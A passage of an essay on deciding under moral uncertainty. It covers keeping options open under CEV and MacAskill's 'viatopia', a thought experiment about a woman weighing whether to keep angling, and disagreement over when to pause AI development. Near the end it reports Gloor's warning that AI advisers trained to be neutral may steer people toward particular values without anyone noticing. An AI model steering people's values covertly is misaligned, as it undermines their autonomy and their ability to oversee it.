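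One reader compared society to a ship and objected to steering it towards a narrow ideal that, by the essay's own account, we will probably miss. The reader preferred to improve the ship so that it keeps moving to better waters, even if it ends up somewhere good but not the best. This approach suits goals that different views share, such as curing diseases. Once those goals are met, people who want bliss and people who want satisfied preferences would disagree about what counts as better.

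### Keeping the options open

The remaining rule is to wait. CEV does this by leaving options open where extrapolation has many outcomes. Yudkowsky adds that where spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing. MacAskill recommends something similar for society. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he thinks we should aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, instead of aiming for one narrow idea of that future.

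Waiting makes sense when some choices are easier to undo than others. If Ruth gives up angling while she thinks, and later becomes lenient Ruth, she will have lost some pleasant weekends. If she keeps angling and later becomes strict Ruth, she will think she did serious wrongs that she can't undo.

But waiting is not neutral, because other people go on catching fish while Ruth considers whether to support a ban, and every one of those fish would matter to strict Ruth. A society that wants to keep its options open also needs institutions powerful enough to stop anyone from closing them, and those institutions might favour some end states over others.

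People also disagree about when to pause AI development. In the discussion with Moorhouse, one reader, like Dai, called for a pause now to make time for metaphilosophy. Someone replied that a pause might be ten times as useful a couple of years later, when AI could help with that work. Gloor warns that even AI advisers trained to be neutral may push people towards particular values without anyone noticing. If he is right, a society that waits for better advisers may have fewer end states left to choose from.
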